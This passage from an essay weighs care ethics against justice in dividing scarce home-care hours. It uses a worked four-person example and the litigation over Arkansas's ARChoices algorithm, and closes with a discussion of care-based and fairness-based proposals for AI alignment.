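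Held means more than that by care, and her framework is supposed to help people decide where justice has priority. The voter's case is easy because elections are a matter of law, where justice comes first. The niece's case is harder because it arises within a family, where Held gives priority to care but adds that people should also meet "the basic requirements of justice". Someone then has to decide whether those requirements include paying the niece. Held can't settle this by asking whether the niece and her uncle have the care they need, because they do. She has to judge how serious the unfairness is, so she has to rely on justice before she can decide how much weight to give it.

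## Choosing one theory for systems that serve whole populations

A relative who knows the niece and her uncle can judge how unfair their arrangement is and speak to the sons about it. A welfare office with a million clients can't know each of them that well. It has to decide in advance how to treat them all, and its staff or software may deal with each person for an hour a year. The designers of such a system may want to base it on one value, so that different offices don't reach opposite decisions by applying different values. A value that guides a good carer well may not be enough for such a system.

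### What one value has to supply

Public services need to treat similar cases alike. If two women with the same injury apply in different towns and one gets half as much help as the other, she has grounds for complaint, however kind the official was. Noddings thought that one person's obligation does not show what another person must do in a similar case, and a public office cannot work on that basis. But someone also has to decide which cases are alike. Two men may have had the same stroke, but one of them may live with his daughter. An office that gives him fewer hours of help because she is there assumes that it is entitled to her evenings.

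Needs usually exceed budgets, so the value also has to provide a rule for deciding which needs to meet. An official who can't meet them all can't use "meet people's needs" to choose among them.

People who lose help should be able to find out why, in terms they can understand and dispute. This rules out some good reasons as well as bad ones. An experienced visiting nurse may correctly sense that one patient will cope with less help than another, but the patient who loses hours has no way to dispute her intuition.

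Clients also disagree about how to live. One man would give up an hour of cleaning for a lift to Friday prayers, and another would rather have a dirty kitchen than let a stranger clean it. Engster's objective standard of good care protects people whose judgment is failing, but an office that applied it closely to everyone would take these choices away.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the decisions. A person with the power to change a decision must be required to hear complaints about it, because publishing a value doesn't make anyone answerable.

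These requirements conflict. An official who attends closely to each client will find it harder to show that she treats them alike, and a formula simple enough to publish will leave out differences that anyone who visited the clients would notice.

### Dividing 120 hours among four people

Suppose a town can pay for 120 hours of home help a week, and four people need 160 between them. Ruth is paralysed and needs 60. Omar and Paul have each had a stroke and need 40. Lena needs 20 so that someone else can sit with her mother, who has dementia. She has looked after her mother alone for six years and is exhausted. The town considers three ways of dividing the hours:

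| | Hours needed | Equal shares | Proportional cuts | Most people to their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Omar | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Paul | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Lena | 20 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| People with enough | | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Equal shares treat unlike cases alike, though they look impartial. Lena gets ten hours she has no use for, while Ruth gets half of what she needs. The town could give Lena 20 hours and split the rest equally among the others, about 33 hours each. Ruth and Omar would then get the same number of hours, even though Ruth needs 50% more.

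Proportional cuts take a quarter of everyone's hours. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, as the AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* explains it, requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. This seems to support proportional cuts, but the hours someone needs measure the size of their claim, not its strength. Lena's claim is the smallest but may be among the strongest, since two people depend on it. Proportional cuts also leave nobody with enough. If Omar needs help with every meal, losing a quarter of his hours could mean missing meals, which is worse than eating each one slightly less comfortably.

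Bringing the most people to their threshold can give Omar, Lena and Paul everything they need and leave Ruth with less than three hours a day. But Ruth, Omar and Lena together need exactly 120 hours, so the town could also bring three people to their threshold by meeting their needs in full and giving Paul nothing. The rule allows either result. Comparing total shortages doesn't settle the choice, because the four are 40 hours short both ways, as they are under proportional cuts. The only difference is who bears the shortage. A town that maximizes the number of people at their threshold and then gives out what remains will usually place the shortage on people like Ruth, because the hours that would meet her needs could meet both Omar's and Lena's.

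Held's view clearly rules out equal shares, which resemble the uniform payments she thinks wrong for people with complicated needs. She would want officials to know each of the four, and she would give weight to Lena's tie to her mother, which no aide can replace. But she says utilitarian norms should roughly guide political institutions, and here those norms could support either proportional cuts or the threshold, so her theory leaves that choice undecided. An hour might do most good for Ruth, if it keeps her out of hospital, or for Omar, if it lets him keep living at home.

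Engster's theory doesn't require the threshold result. He wants everyone to have enough, and proportional cuts give enough to nobody, but this doesn't commit him to maximising the number of people who have enough. His theory would also forbid leaving Ruth with 20 hours if she then went unfed or developed bedsores, because he thinks people owe it to one another to meet needs such as food and protection from harm. A follower of Engster could divide up the needs before dividing up the hours. Suppose Ruth's meals, washing and turning at night take 35 hours, Omar's and Paul's most urgent needs take 20 each, and Lena must have 10 in order to sleep. The town can cover all of this with 85 hours and then argue about the other 35. This seems better than any of the three original divisions, though Engster's theory does not settle how to divide the 35. If the town could afford 160 hours, his theory also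 gives all four people a complaint against the budget.

Kittay has the strongest reason to reject the threshold result. She criticised Rawls for designing his principles around cooperating citizens and leaving her daughter Sesha with whatever remained, and Ruth's 20 hours are what remains after the town has satisfied everyone else. Kittay's principle that people should receive care according to their need supports proportional cuts, but doulia also gives Lena a claim of her own as a carer. If the town protects Lena's 20 hours and cuts the others in proportion, Ruth gets about 43 hours and Omar and Paul about 29 each. Ruth loses about two hours, and each of the men about an hour and a half, compared with cutting Lena's hours too. Protecting Lena in this way is a natural extension of Kittay's theory, which doesn't itself rank carers' claims above those of the people they care for.

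The town also has a prudential reason to protect Lena. If she collapses, her mother may need 50 hours of paid help, which would raise the total need from 160 hours to 190. This reason is weaker for carers who would never give up, who most need the protection of doulia.

Tronto's theory supports none of the three divisions in advance. The four would have to discuss them with the aides and the taxpayers, and Lena could come only if somebody sat with her mother. A simple vote among the four would be a poor way to end the discussion, because Omar, Paul and Lena all do better under the threshold than under proportional cuts and could outvote Ruth three to one. Tronto holds that an allocation must fit a commitment to equality, which gives Ruth grounds to object but doesn't settle how many hours she should get. Tronto would also want to know who set the figure of 120, and which residents had excused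 themselves from providing the other 40.

### Arkansas's formula for home care

Arkansas had to make this kind of decision for about 8,800 people. Its ARChoices programme pays for help at home for people who are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home and are on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. For years, state nurses used their professional judgment to decide how much help each person got. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the federal appeals ruling *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022).

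The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The University of Michigan's IHPI reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that states also want to contain costs as more people need help. Yet cutting home care can cost more than it saves. The department estimated that serving someone in ARChoices cost about $18,000 in total on average, compared with about $50,000 in a nursing home or other institution.

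Those estimates appear in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who sued the state. According to the fact sheet, a nurse still asked each person more than 280 questions, but the algorithm then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Before the change, people could receive up to 48 or 56 hours a week, depending on their programme. Afterwards most could get fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

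The state's own review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Those who sued in state court alleged that they had lost 43 percent of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid said that some clients were "lying in their own waste" and that others had bedsores because nobody came to turn them.

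Some people gained hours. Ginger Elder, who later sued over a different cut, received more hours in 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to the plaintiffs' account in a court order published by Justia. But the state released no figures on the size of the cuts or increases, so nobody outside could tell whether hours had moved towards people who needed them more. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60 percent of them. This suggests that the shortage fell on people like Ruth, although people with the biggest losses are probably the most likely to look for a lawyer.

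An algorithm should at least give the same hours to two people with the same needs, but Arkansas lost part of this advantage. The company that supplied the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered the mistake only during a lawsuit. According to the lawyers' fact sheet, the state's software and the founder of the method produced different results for the same client at a federal trial. The state admitted that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

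The courts dealt mostly with this failure to give reasons. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), after a three-day hearing, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed Ethel Jacobs's claims that the programme lacked ascertainable standards but ruled for her on her claims about notice. When the state cut someone's hours, it now had to explain why in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to that person's health. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm altogether because the department had not given the public proper notice when it adopted the rule.

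De Liban said the department could let nurses decide again, but a federal official told the state it could not, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department brought the algorithm back under an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt of court, a finding the state's Supreme Court later overturned five to two. The department then wrote a permanent rule, took public comments and held five hearings, and Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. By then, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. People already in the programme had gained some protection, but applicants had to wait for any help.

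In January 2019 the state adopted another algorithm-based assessment. The new assessment ended Elder's help and reduced that of two other people, each of whom had been getting 30 to 33 hours a week. All three appealed and asked to keep their hours until a hearing, as the law allowed. The state cut their services anyway, which it later called a mistake, and they went without them for two to three months. The state settled the case for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). It also agreed that anyone who appeals a cut by the deadline will automatically keep their benefits during the appeal, unless they choose not to.

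None of these rulings set how many hours of care a person with a given disability should have. They secured clients an explanation of decisions about their hours and a way to appeal. Engster's theory of care supports the clients' most basic complaint, that the hours no longer covered their vital needs. He also thinks that people who use a programme should help to design it, and a few users with cerebral palsy might have spotted the company's mistake before anyone went without a bath.

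Kittay's doulia applies to the relatives and friends the algorithm didn't count. Legal Aid advised clients to log the extra help these people gave in place of the lost hours. Part of the state's savings came from relatives' and friends' time. Tronto's care-receiving phase, in which carers check how their help has turned out, was also largely missing, because the state did not regularly keep statistics on the people whose hours it had cut.

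A nurse who knew a client well could see what the 280 questions had missed, so Held's preference for attention to particular people might be a reason to bring back the nurses' discretion. But nobody published evidence that two nurses would have given the same client the same hours, and federal officials had wanted a more objective tool. It would probably be better to publish a rule and let a nurse depart from it if she writes down why, so that the client can appeal and other clients can ask for the same exception.

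### Care and fairness in proposals for AI

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable goals and values, have drawn on both care and justice. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, base their "6-Pack of Care" on Tronto. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, AI systems should be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive, and should support solidarity, five principles that correspond to Tronto's five phases of care. The sixth principle, symbiosis, is that AI should be a good that communities share and should have a sense of "enoughness". Tang and Green present the principles as complementing other approaches to alignment, so they do not claim to have found a single value basis.

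At Oxford in March, Tang (2026) described how Taiwan dealt with scam advertisements that impersonated real people. Citizens met to draft remedies. Eighty-five percent endorsed the core package, and the rest said they could live with it. Within a year such advertisements had fallen by 94 percent. This is good evidence that ordinary people can produce policy that a government can enforce. It is weaker evidence about scarcity, because nobody at the meeting needed the scam advertisements, whereas Ruth might not be able to live with 20 hours.

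Tang avoids the problem of scale. At the same event, Tang argued that AI has to scale down to local systems to fit people's different needs, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*. The slides of a related talk, *⿻ Plurality*, recommend a "hyper-local, parochial moral scope". In a speech published by archive.tw (2026), Tang compares such care to a mother's love for her baby, which Tang calls "a particular love".

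Local systems leave a good deal of room for different ways of life, and people can more easily find out who runs them. But if every town had its own system, Ruth might get 45 hours in one town and 20 in the next, and the people running each system would have no reason to compare the two. Someone would still have to divide money between the towns, and love for a particular person, such as a mother's for her baby, doesn't show how to do that.

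Speakers at the conference also worried about "care washing", in which systems appear caring without any caring motive behind them. Tronto urged people to think of AI as an institution instead of a tool, which directs attention to the companies that profit from it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) adds that care is morally neutral until people reflect on it, since a drug cartel cares about its operation as much as a medical charity does. It also discusses a fear that powerful AI systems might look after people in ways that spoil them and make them passive. A system that made all of Omar's decisions for him, even if it made them well, would fail in this way.

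The main alternative on the side of justice comes from Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind and also spoke at the conference. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take this further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), where they treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two common proposals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties. Among the four people in the town, for example, an assistant that was as helpful as possible to Paul would ask for hours that Ruth needs.

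Gabriel and Keeling also think that both proposals neglect the need to justify how AI systems operate. Elsewhere Gabriel argues that when norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. On this view, Ruth could object to a rule that goes only by the number of people helped, since she would be the worst-off person under it. But fair treatment depends on somebody knowing people's claims. Lena's mother cannot state hers, and Lena may be too tired to fill in the form. Finding such claims takes the attentiveness that care theorists describe, so a fair procedure needs it too.

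Making a procedure fair enough is also hard. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine three ways of giving AI systems values: asking large numbers of people, training models on human ratings of their answers, and training them on a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods makes a model's controversial answers politically legitimate.

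In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, the company says that it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", combined with the practical wisdom to apply them skilfully. This makes care mainly a motive, as Slote does, though the demand for skill brings it closer to a practice. Anthropic's approach also resembles the Arkansas nurses' discretion more than the algorithm that replaced it, but a model's blind spot can affect everyone who uses it, rather than just one nurse's clients.

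OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly for the sake of fairness, because people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does in order to question it. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI also changed its rules on fairness and kindness, from telling the model to "encourage" them to telling it to show and uphold them. That seems to make fairness a standard for the model's own conduct as well as something it recommends to users.

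Publishing a model's principles shows only part of how it will behave, because general principles rarely settle how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that a substantial share of the human judgments used to train models concern cases where the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Many important choices therefore appear only in what a model does once people are using it, and an audit based on texts from elsewhere can miss them.

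The same would be true if the town used such a model to divide its 120 hours. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in a commentary that Anthropic's constitution is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude. Ruth could read all of it without learning why she got 45 hours. She would need the kind of notice that the federal judge ordered in Ethel Jacobs's case, with a plain explanation that refers to her own condition. She would also need an official with the authority to change the number.
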